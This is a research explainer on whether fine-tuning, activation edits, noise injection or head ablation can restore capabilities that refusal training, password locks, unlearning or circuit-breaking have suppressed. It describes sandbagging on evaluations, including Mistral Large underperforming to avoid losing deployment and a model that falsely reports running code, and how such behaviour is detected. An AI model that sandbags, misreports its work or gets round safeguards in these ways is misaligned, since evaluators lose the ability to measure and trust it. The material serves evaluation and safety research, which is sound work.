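# Whether fine-tuning can reactivate locked or suppressed capabilities in language models

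## What it means to suppress a capability, and who can change a model's weights

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives, called the prompt, and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers do most of this training in one long run over a vast body of text, then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller datasets. Fine-tuning can give a model new skills or a particular writing style. It can also make the model decline requests it used to fulfil, answer badly where it used to answer well, or respond as if a subject had never been in its training data.

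Some of these removals are easy to undo. For example, a model might fail almost every problem in a set of school algebra, then solve most of the problems it has not seen after a few minutes of training on a handful of worked solutions. The model may have been able to do algebra all along, with something keeping the ability out of its answers, or the training may have taught it algebra. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look exactly alike before the training. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. An absent ability has to be taught, and the information needed for that is a higher and more predictable barrier.

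### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines three terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability itself. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a person if the model possesses it but the person doesn't know a prompt that elicits it, so the same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor and known to the developer.

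Under these definitions, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might reveal it. A model can also possess an ability without exhibiting it even if nobody intended this. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Possession in this sense covers only abilities that a prompt can bring out, not those that would take a little fine-tuning. The broader term *suppressed capability* covers both kinds, and means an ability the model still has but does not show under ordinary prompts.

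Developers and researchers suppress capabilities in three main ways. Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests, so a user who asks how to pick a lock gets an apology even though the model could have explained it. Password locking trains a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a set string, so a locked coding model writes faulty programs for anyone who doesn't type it. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge while keeping the rest. For example, a developer might want a model to lose what it learned about dangerous viruses but still explain how vaccines work.

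A user can recognise a refusal and may suspect that the model has an answer, but faulty code from a locked model looks like the work of a weak model. This makes locked models useful for studying sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability on an evaluation. A wrong answer after unlearning is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Greenblatt and colleagues took the research available in 2024 to indicate that many refusal and unlearning methods only hide capabilities, since jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards) can often bring them back. They were more cautious about fine-tuning, writing that when further training undoes safety training, it is not necessarily clear whether it elicits a hidden capability or re-introduces a lost one.

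### What a fine-tuning step does

Fine-tuning usually starts from demonstrations, which are examples of a task with a good answer. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and θ for all the weights together. The model assigns the answer a probability p(y | x; θ), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in turn. The loss on the example is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −ln p(y | x; θ).

An answer with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9, and at a probability of 0.6 the loss is about 0.5. The training software next computes the gradient of the loss. This holds one number for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

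θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇ℓ(θ(old); x, y).

The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. The cycle then repeats with the next example or batch of examples. *Tinker*, a training service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, has a separate command for each half of the cycle. One computes gradients from the customer's data and loss, and the other uses them to update the model.

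Training changes the same weights the model uses for every other prompt. This is why training on five algebra problems can change its answer to a sixth, and can also disturb a refusal or a lock that appears nowhere in the training data. Practical optimisers refine the simple rule above. Donoway and colleagues stress that how much a model absorbs from a dataset depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and other settings as well as on the data. A failed attempt to bring an ability back may therefore reflect a poor training setup.

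Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning that uses rewards instead of demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a method as fine-tuning only if it updates the model's parameters, which excludes methods that change only the prompt, such as adding instructions, worked examples or retrieved documents.

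Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights fixed and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large weight matrix W with W + γBA, where A and B are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially equivalent to the original. Removing the adapter after training restores the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments in which adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Attempts at reactivation tend to use little data, so an adapter should usually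 be enough.

### Levels of access

Whether an outsider can take such a step depends on what the developer makes available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens the whole system, including the weights. For fine-tuning, it is necessary to distinguish four arrangements.

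| Access | What the outsider can do | Can the outsider cause a weight update? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read replies | No |
| Queries with token probabilities | Also see how probable the model made each token | No |
| Fine-tuning interface | Upload training data; the provider trains and hosts the result | Yes, on the provider's terms |
| Full weights | Read, copy, edit and train the model | Yes, without restriction |

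Token probabilities can still be informative, though reading them does not change the model. They may show, for example, that a model gives the right answer a 2 per cent probability, which a handful of sampled replies would probably miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect these probabilities to give more accurate estimates of capability than sampling alone.

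Researchers classify access to a fine-tuning interface in different ways. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as impossible under black-box and grey-box access but possible under what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues put training on custom data under grey-box access and training with a custom loss function under white-box access. Li and colleagues call access to a fine-tuning interface black-box, because the customer only uploads data and observes outputs. Because these labels differ, the claim that black-box access excludes fine-tuning is true only if "black-box" means queries alone.

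Interfaces also differ in how much access they give. Tinker trains adapters on models whose weights are already public, accepts the customer's own loss function and lets the customer download the trained weights, so it comes close to full access. The same model can be available at more than one level of access. Thinking Machines published the full weights of its model Inkling and also offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Providers can also withdraw access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026 and to most inactive customers on 2 July, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

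### How much comes back, and how fast

The usual yardstick for reactivation is the recovered fraction, the share of the gap between suppressed and unsuppressed performance that an intervention closes:

recovered fraction = (score after tuning − suppressed score) ÷ (unsuppressed score − suppressed score).

Suppose a model solves 62 per cent of a set of algebra problems, but only 12 per cent after someone suppresses the ability. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations then raises its score to 57 per cent. The recovered fraction is (57 − 12) ÷ (62 − 12) = 0.9.

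The ratio has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure how much of a strong model's potential survives training on a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula. A value of 0 means the intervention recovered nothing, and a value of 1 means it closed the gap. The value can exceed 1 if the tuning also teaches the model something. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure breaks down when the lower reference score exceeds the upper one. It is also unreliable when the two scores are close, because a chance fluctuation of two points across a four-point gap looks like a recovery of one half.

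A high recovered fraction alone does not show that the model already had the ability. Another model that never learned algebra might also score 12 per cent, rise only to 14 per cent after eight demonstrations, and need 50,000 to reach 57. Against the same ceiling of 62, its recovered fraction would also be 0.9. The two models differ in how much data they needed. Eight worked solutions are far too few to teach algebra to a model that lacks it, but they may be enough to show a model that already knows algebra which of its existing ways of answering to use.

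Donoway and colleagues describe this in terms of information. An example that fits only one of m equally likely rules removes log₂ m bits of a learner's uncertainty, or ten bits if there are 1,024 rules. They give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can produce all three only needs to learn which kind of response the task requires.

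Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula for training on rewards that leads to a similar conclusion. It assumes the common set-up in which a penalty of strength β keeps the tuned model close to the original. At the optimum, the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one equal the original log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, training adds 10 to the log-odds. If the original model favoured the wrong answer by a thousand to one, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to 3.1, and the right answer becomes about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. If the log-odds started at −60, they rise to −50, and in practice the right answer still never appears. Li and Liu count the first kind of change as elicitation because the behaviour was already within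 practical reach. Practical reach depends on how much sampling and search one allows, so the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one is a matter of degree.

Measurements mostly support this view. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model's weights. *Bits That Count* (ICML) reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and that in many cases a single example unlocked a large part of the maximum performance.

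The contrast is weaker for isolated facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked models as they learned the identifiers of terms in a medical catalogue. Early learning ran at 21.1 per cent per epoch (one pass through the training data) for identifiers that a model had latent knowledge of, and at 9.7 per cent for the rest. Models stopped learning the first group by epoch 10 but kept learning the others through epoch 20. This roughly twofold difference is a much less decisive clue than a thousandfold one. The contrast is probably weaker partly because learning one identifier helps little with the next.

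Early gains can also mislead. If a test accepts only answers in the form "The answer is X", a few examples will teach the model that form, and its score will jump even if it is no better at the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because weak demonstrations or a badly chosen learning rate can delay the return of an ability the model never lost.

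The result also depends on how much of the model the training can change. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, worked with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that on rare prompts falsely reports having run code. They trained it on blatant examples of that behaviour while updating only 5 per cent of an adapter's parameters. The behaviour reached 0.64 of the level it reached when the whole adapter was trainable. With the same restriction, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0.00. When the whole adapter was trainable, the model learned all three. These behaviours are tendencies rather than skills, but in both cases fast learning is weak evidence that something was already in the model unless it is compared with a model or behaviour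 known to start from nothing.

Outsiders often have neither such a comparison nor the score from before the suppression for a released model. With a password-locked model, anyone who has the password can get the missing score by measuring the unsuppressed performance directly.

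## How a capability is locked behind a password, and what the lock looks like inside the model

Fabien Roger (2023) introduced password-locked models in the forum post *Password-locked models* to test whether capability evaluations work on a model that performs below its ability, and how well an AI company could hide what its models can do. Roger's first examples were small models from the open Pythia family, trained to add single-digit numbers. The training solutions were always correct for sums of up to six numbers. For sums of seven to ten numbers, they were correct only if the prompt contained the password, and otherwise they left out the seventh number and all later ones. Without the password, a model that learns this appears able to add but unable to handle long sums.

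Roger described these models as reverse Trojans. In a Trojan, or backdoored model, a secret trigger brings out behaviour that the owner doesn't want. A password brings out the good behaviour, so many defences against Trojans don't carry over. A reader asked why a company wouldn't use ordinary software to check for the password and choose between a good model and a bad one. One reply was that an auditor with the weights and the code would see such a check, but could not tell that a model had been locked through training.

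### Building the lock

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure that uses a strong policy and a weak one, where a policy is anything that produces an answer to a prompt. For programming, they made the strong policy by fine-tuning DeepSeek-7B-Coder, a capable open model, on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4. They made the weak policy by fine-tuning the much smaller Pythia-1B to imitate the strong one. Pythia-1B can't match the strong policy's answers, but without this fine-tuning it often makes no meaningful attempt at the task.

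The team then drew one answer from each policy for every problem and combined them into a single dataset:

D_lock = {(x, y) : y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ~ π_strong(x)}.

Here x is a problem, pwd is the password, and "y ~ π(x)" means that y is an answer sampled from policy π. Each problem appears twice in the dataset, once without the password and with a weak answer, and once between two copies of the password and with a strong answer. Finally, the team trained a fresh copy of the capable model on this dataset, computing the loss only on the answers.

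The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the weak examples, 80 per cent had other text in its place, such as a chess opening, a random identifier or a remark about swordfish, and the rest had nothing. A model trained this way can't treat every unusual addition to the prompt as the password. The choice of password had very little effect on the results. The team also used language and notation as the key, training a model to do well on mathematics problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation. When the team left one category of problems out of the locking dataset, the model was locked on that category too.

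They applied the procedure to four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Model locked | Weak model | Source of strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4 solutions |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4 solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same model, fine-tuned and then trained on preferences between answers |
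| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers themselves |

For the critiques, GPT-4 inserted a mistake into a working program and explained it, and the locked model had to find that mistake. The MMLU prompts included one question with its correct answer, so the model learned to answer badly even when shown a good example. The team split each task's problems into four separate sets, with 40 per cent for building the lock, 30 per cent for trying to undo it, 20 per cent for the final scores and 10 per cent for training the weak policy.

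### Weak answers, wrong answers and refusals

The same training method can produce quite different locks, depending on the weak responses in the dataset. If those responses imitate a smaller model, the locked model makes plausible attempts and matches the smaller model's score, so it looks like a weak model.

Some later studies train the model to give wrong answers instead. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, presented each of 240 science questions twice, once with the password and the correct letter, and once without the password and with a wrong letter. This is a cruder disguise, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it reliably, so a score far below chance is itself evidence of a hidden ability. Guessing on a four-option test scores about 25 per cent, but one locked model in a companion study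 dropped by 98 points without its password, to at most 2 per cent.

A developer could also fill the weak half with refusals. This suits a company that wants to charge for a feature, since customers should know that it exists. When a lock instead imitates weak answers, the model's attempts vary in quality, and an outsider can train it by rewarding the better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their weak policies leave some of this signal because they learned from strong answers. A model that always refuses gives an outsider no attempts to rank, but someone with good demonstrations can still train it on those.

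### A gate along one direction

The dataset determines how a locked model behaves, but not how the network implements the lock. Training might have damaged the programming skill and kept a separate copy for prompts with the password, or it might have left the skill intact and added a switch that the password controls. Recent experiments on the models' internals support the second explanation, at least for ordinary locks.

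A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which each layer reads and adds to. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded these points for about 40 questions, each with and without the password. At each layer they subtracted the average without the password from the average with it, then scaled the result to length one to get a direction v, which points from locked to unlocked. In 2023, a reader of Roger's post had suggested computing much the same difference to find the part of the network that does the unlocking.

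Their intervention, which they call reference-grafting, changes the model's position along v and nothing else:

h(new) = h − (h·v)v + t*v.

The product h·v is the coordinate of the activations h along v. The formula replaces that coordinate with t*, its average value when the password is present. The edit leaves the weights unchanged and uses the same t* for every question, so it can't supply any answers. Le and colleagues applied it at five layers, using a search procedure that chose them by how closely the edited model's output matched the model's output with the password.

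They tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on school science questions. The edit recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap on questions not used to fit it. Random edits recovered 0 or 1 per cent. Four of the models show the range (figures are average percentages of the gap recovered):

| Model | Coordinate set to unlocked value | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero | Noise added to weights |
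|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |

Setting the coordinate to zero is unreliable because zero can fall short of the value at which the capability returns. In the smallest model, the coordinate was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Le and colleagues moved it between these values in steps and measured accuracy at each. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around +31, which is 61 per cent of the way across, and then levelled off. Zero is only 29 per cent of the way across, well short of the rise. In other models the unlocked value is close to zero, so setting the coordinate to zero is enough. Le and colleagues call the lock a thresholded gate, and they use it to explain why steering failed on locked models in an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*.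 Steering there added a fixed amount to the activations, which may not be enough to move them past the threshold.

The gate depends little on the subject. A direction fitted on school science also unlocked answers to questions about hazardous biology, and the reverse worked too. But the gate does depend on how the capability was suppressed. Directions from models prompted to answer badly were nearly perpendicular to those from models trained with a lock, and recovered about 0 per cent of the lost performance when applied to the trained models.

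Grafting matches fine-tuning's scores but can't replace it, because it needs activations from the unlocked state, and the obvious way to get those from a password-locked model is to enter the password. With the password, two to five pairs of prompts were enough, but without it the best attempt recovered only about 28 per cent. Fine-tuning needs good answers but no password. The grafting result is valuable because it shows that, in these models, the suppressed skill is intact and one number at a handful of layers holds it back.

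The code generation results support this less firmly. Three coding models recovered 92 to 105 per cent, but Qwen3-4B, a general model, recovered 39 per cent. It also wrote worse code when the researchers applied the same edit with the password present.

### Where the gate sits, and how exact the password is

Tan and colleagues also asked why the edit works at some layers and fails at others. In their account, early layers write the lock's setting onto the direction v, and a later layer reads it and uses it to determine the answer. If the edit comes too early, a later layer overwrites it, and if it comes too late, the answer has already moved into other parts of the activations. An edit at a single layer between those points should be enough.

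It was enough in 28 of 33 runs on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. Those runs include models that sandbagged because of a prompt or reinforcement learning. Among the fine-tuned password locks alone, it was enough in 12 of 15. The layer with the strongest write also predicted the best layer to edit (a correlation of 0.84), as the account implies. But in one password-locked copy of Mistral-7B, writing and answering were spread over about fifteen layers, and editing every layer in the upper two-thirds of the network recovered only 16 per cent. Ordinary training can therefore unintentionally produce a lock that is spread across many layers.

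Tan and colleagues also tried a second intervention. They ran the password through the model once, stored what the attention mechanism (the part that lets each token draw on earlier ones) computed for it, and inserted the stored values while the model answered prompts without the password. This fully recovered the locked capability. But they also prove that the procedure gives the same answers as typing the password, so the recovery is weak evidence by itself.

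A record made from a wrong password, with the digits 0000 in place of 7731, worked as well as one made from the true password, and so did a record made from a different rare word and number. By the same proof, typing those strings should have unlocked the models. Removing the vertical bars around the password cut recovery to between 60 and 70 per cent, and shorter fragments recovered less. So these locks respond to something like "a string of this general form", unlike a password check in software, which accepts only one string. This may be because the training recipe contrasted the password with no password at all, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues filled most of their weak examples with decoys.

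### Why a small gate should be easy to train away

If a lock is one coordinate with a threshold, that would help explain why a little fine-tuning could undo it. This is an inference from the grafting results, which come from editing activations and do not show what happens to the lock during training.

A change in the weights affects the loss on a demonstration partly through *a*, the coordinate along *v*, so the gradient contains the term (∂ℓ/∂a)(∂a/∂θ). In a locked model, raising *a* makes a good answer more likely on nearly every problem, whatever its subject. The factor ∂ℓ/∂a therefore has the same sign for almost all demonstrations, and their effects on the gate add up. When a model learns a new skill instead, separate problems require separate changes, many of which cancel or interfere. Moving the gate also takes few parameters, because a rank-one change to one weight matrix, the smallest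 change a LoRA adapter can make, is enough to push a layer's output along *v*.

Accuracy hardly changes until the coordinate is more than halfway across, but training still has a signal to follow before then. The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, even when that answer isn't the model's top choice, which is all that accuracy measures. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the loss falls from 3.9 to 2.3, while accuracy may not change.

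In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few gradient steps on a related task can bring the wrapped capability back.

### Locks that rewrite the whole state

Circuit-breaking produces a lock without this weak point. Tan and colleagues began with an ordinary password lock and then trained it again to scramble its own activations whenever the password was missing. With h for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original lock on the same text, the second stage minimises

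α · mean of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on prompts without the password + mean of ‖h − h₀‖² on prompts with it.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the first term pushes the locked activations away from their old direction at every layer from 30 to 80 per cent of the way up the network. The second term keeps the unlocked activations where they were. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and too large a value ruins the model's performance even with the password.

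On these models, the single-layer edit failed at every layer, with a median recovery of 2 per cent. Le and colleagues got −11 per cent from their five-layer edit, compared with 99 per cent on the same lock before circuit-breaking. They also fitted a more elaborate map from locked to unlocked activations, which reproduced the unlocked pattern closely and matched the coordinate along v almost exactly, but recovered nothing. They think the later layers scramble the activations again after each edit. Tan and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that each layer in the band writes the lock's setting and part of the bad answer in the same step, so there is no point between the two at which to intervene.

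The model still has the ability. With the password, its accuracy stayed within four points of the original model's, and removing the adapter that did the scrambling restored the ordinary lock.

An evaluator can also mistakenly report success on a circuit-broken model. The grafting edit seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap on a released model from *The Elicitation Game* when Le and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share they could count as genuine recovery fell to 35 per cent.

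If ordinary locks are easy to train away because they depend on a small gate, circuit-broken ones should resist fine-tuning better. The evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent of the gap on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model. But Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, fine-tuned two pairs of locked Mistral models and found the opposite. The circuit-broken versions reached 58 and 29 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 and 18 per cent for the plain password locks. The paper's results varied a good deal from run to run, so the training set-up may matter as much as the type of lock.

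### Noise and attention heads

Someone who can change the weights but has neither the password nor good demonstrations might try damaging the model at random. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to the weights, increased the size of the noise in small steps, and recorded the best score. They reasoned that noise almost never improves a model that is already doing its best, but may break whatever is holding a sandbagging model back before it breaks the skill.

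Researchers tested the effect of noise on two password-locked models. Without the password, noise raised a mathematics model to five times its locked score on school arithmetic problems and a Mistral model to about three times its locked score on questions about hazardous knowledge. With the password in the prompt, noise brought almost no improvement in either model.

The near-zero recoveries in Le and colleagues' eleven models need not contradict Tice and colleagues' results, because the two studies measure different things. A locked model that goes from 2 to 10 per cent has multiplied its score by five but closed only a tenth of an 80-point gap. Tice and colleagues also took the maximum over about a hundred noise levels and five random draws, which favours lucky results, especially from a low starting score. The gate may also explain why noise does little. Two random directions in these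 models' activations have a cosine of only about 0.03, so most of a random disturbance does not lie along v. On present evidence, noise is more useful for flagging possible sandbagging than for recovering the full ability.

Niyigaba and colleagues damaged their models more selectively. They studied attention heads, the components within each layer that carry information from one token to another. On 400 MMLU questions, they measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together, linked the quarter of pairs that did so most strongly, and grouped the heads into densely linked communities. They repeated this for four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, comparing a prompt that asked for honest answers with one that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly.

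Under the second prompt, heads had fewer links within their own community in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of finding communities. The drop ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all possible links. This effect is small but larger than that of rewording the honest prompt, which changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

The team then silenced the heads that had lost the most links, at the last token before the answer. Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 24 to 53 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 27 to 65. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads left both scores roughly unchanged. Across all 16 combinations, accuracy under the honest prompt never fell by more than 1.25 points. The links therefore help locate heads that take part in the suppression, though the team does not claim that losing links causes it.

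These models were following a prompt, and the same treatment was much less effective on trained locks. The team tested two password-locked Mistral models. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to the correct answer was enough to produce 57 and 50 per cent accuracy. Also silencing heads added half a percentage point in one model and nothing in the other. When the team instead trained a small set of parameters at the selected heads, accuracy reached about 52 per cent in both models. This was well above ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations, but no better overall than the opening phrase. These two locks were therefore weak even against someone who could not change the weights, provided the service let users write the start of a reply. Greenblatt and colleagues say that they made no special effort to protect their locks against jailbreaks.

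### How far the findings reach

Researchers built almost all of these locks, and their methods favour a simple switch. The training data pair the same questions with strong and weak answers, and only a piece of text, such as a password, distinguishes the two cases. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model can learn this distinction as a simple hard-coded rule, whereas abilities that go unused for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. Good answers may also be harder to elicit in those natural cases, because a locked model has recently been trained on good answers in the strong half of its dataset.

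Sandbagging learned from rewards is closer to the natural case. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording so that no fixed string could serve as the trigger. Their edit still recovered 95 to 101 per cent of the ability when the answer was a single letter. When the model wrote free-form answers, the suppression spread across many tokens, and in three of four usable runs no edit recovered the ability without spoiling the text.

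Tice and colleagues did not tell Mistral Large to underperform, but they let it find a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It scored 67 per cent on 30 problems, while two copies with random noise added scored 100 per cent. This suggests that noise can undo some suppression that no one trained in, but the test was small and covered only one model, and the researchers still supplied the incentive to underperform.

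*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. The team trained 61 small "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known flaw or habit so that others can test methods on them. The habits were harmless, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and the team used seven training methods tuned to produce each habit about equally often. Techniques for reading the habit from the activations worked far better on some versions than on others, and often did worst when the team had mixed the habit into the model's normal training data rather than adding it afterwards. None of these habits was a lock, but nearly all the trained locks described here were added afterwards, like the habits that proved easier to read.

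Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern on a toy problem, using models of 18 million parameters that applied short chains of simple functions to a few digits. Some models learned the task fully before the team locked them. Others had the lock in their training data from the first step, with half of the functions doing nothing unless the password was present. Unlocking the second kind to the same level took two to four times as much data, though still only a small amount.

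## Unlocking a model by training on demonstrations or on rewards

If a small gate suppresses an intact skill, a little training should restore the skill, even without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their four locked tasks. They fine-tuned the locked model on prompts that never included the password, then compared its new score with its locked score and with its score when given the password, which serves as the ceiling. Each score is the share of unseen problems a model solves when it always picks its most probable next token, averaged over three runs.

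The team avoided training on answers from the strong policy used to build the lock, because an evaluator who suspects a hidden skill doesn't know which style of good answer the model can produce most easily. Instead, GPT-4 wrote the demonstration programs and mathematics solutions. The demonstration critiques were the original explanations of the planted mistakes, and the demonstrations for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, were the correct letters.

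### What a single demonstration does

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MATH, the locked model scored about 3 per cent without the password and about 45 per cent with it, judging by the plots. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the team, said in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that eight examples brought back most of that performance. Recovery was much slower on MMLU, where the locked model started at about 35 per cent and needed a few hundred examples to close most of the gap.

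For k demonstrations, with k below 256, the team tried 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes through the data and reported whichever did best. A model with a single worked solution therefore trained on it at least 256 times, yet it did more than memorise that solution, because it began to solve problems it had never seen. Choosing the number of passes by test score inflates the results a little, but picking the best of three options can't explain gains this large. Each run took about an hour on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

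Worked examples in the prompt did not unlock the mathematics model. The team put between one and ten solved problems before each question, and the model's score stayed low unless the password was also there. Two simple jailbreaks also failed, as did paraphrases of the password that weren't very close to the original. The locked model had learned to answer weakly after almost any text except the password, but this did not prevent further training from changing its weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a later blinded test, also found that training elicited capabilities consistently, while prompting was unreliable.

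The result also holds for newer and larger models. Le and colleagues' activation edit matched fine-tuning on eleven models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they still call fine-tuning the most reliable method that changes the weights. They note that in *The Elicitation Game*, only fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability to write code. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning can fall short if the demonstrations are often wrong or the model can't imitate them well.

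### Why a letter teaches less than a solution

A locked model already contains two ways of answering, and a demonstration has to show which one to use. One way to measure how strongly an answer y points to the strong policy is

evidence = log₂ [π_strong(y | x) ÷ π_weak(y | x)].

This quantity is a sum over the answer's tokens, so one program can outweigh dozens of single-letter answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong policy gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 and the weak policy gives it 0.35. That letter adds about 0.8 bits. If a program runs to 300 tokens and the strong policy makes each one, on average, 1.2 times as probable as the weak policy does, the program adds about 79 bits.

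By this count, an ideal learner would need only about a dozen letters to be fairly sure, but the locked model needed hundreds. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference. With eight MMLU questions and up to 128 passes, a model can reduce its loss by memorising eight letters, which doesn't help it answer other questions. A long program is harder to memorise token by token, and the model can make most of its tokens likely at once by switching to the strong way of answering. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest both explanations: long answers are more informative, and they are harder to memorise. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU, which may have slowed recovery further.

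### Demonstrations that hold the score down

Poor demonstrations also limit how well a locked model performs after training. The team repeated the experiment with answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker open model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but below their own ceilings, often far below, and adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap.

This happens because the loss falls when the model makes the demonstrated answer more probable, whether or not that answer is right. Early in training, the strong way of answering may fit Llama-7B's correct solutions better than the weak way does. Further training then lowers the loss by teaching the model to reproduce the mistakes too. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models stayed above Llama-7B because they couldn't imitate all of its errors.

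This suggests stopping early, after the lock opens but before the model has learned the mistakes. The team looked for such a moment and found one only for MATH with Llama-7B's samples, where the score briefly rose slightly above its final level. A lock can remove even this brief gain. The team trained some models with two passwords, one for strong answers and one for intermediate ones. These models matched the intermediate demonstrations faster and more closely, and overshot less.

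When Anthropic assessed Claude 3 for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that the plateau weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test, because a low score might reflect the older model's limits.

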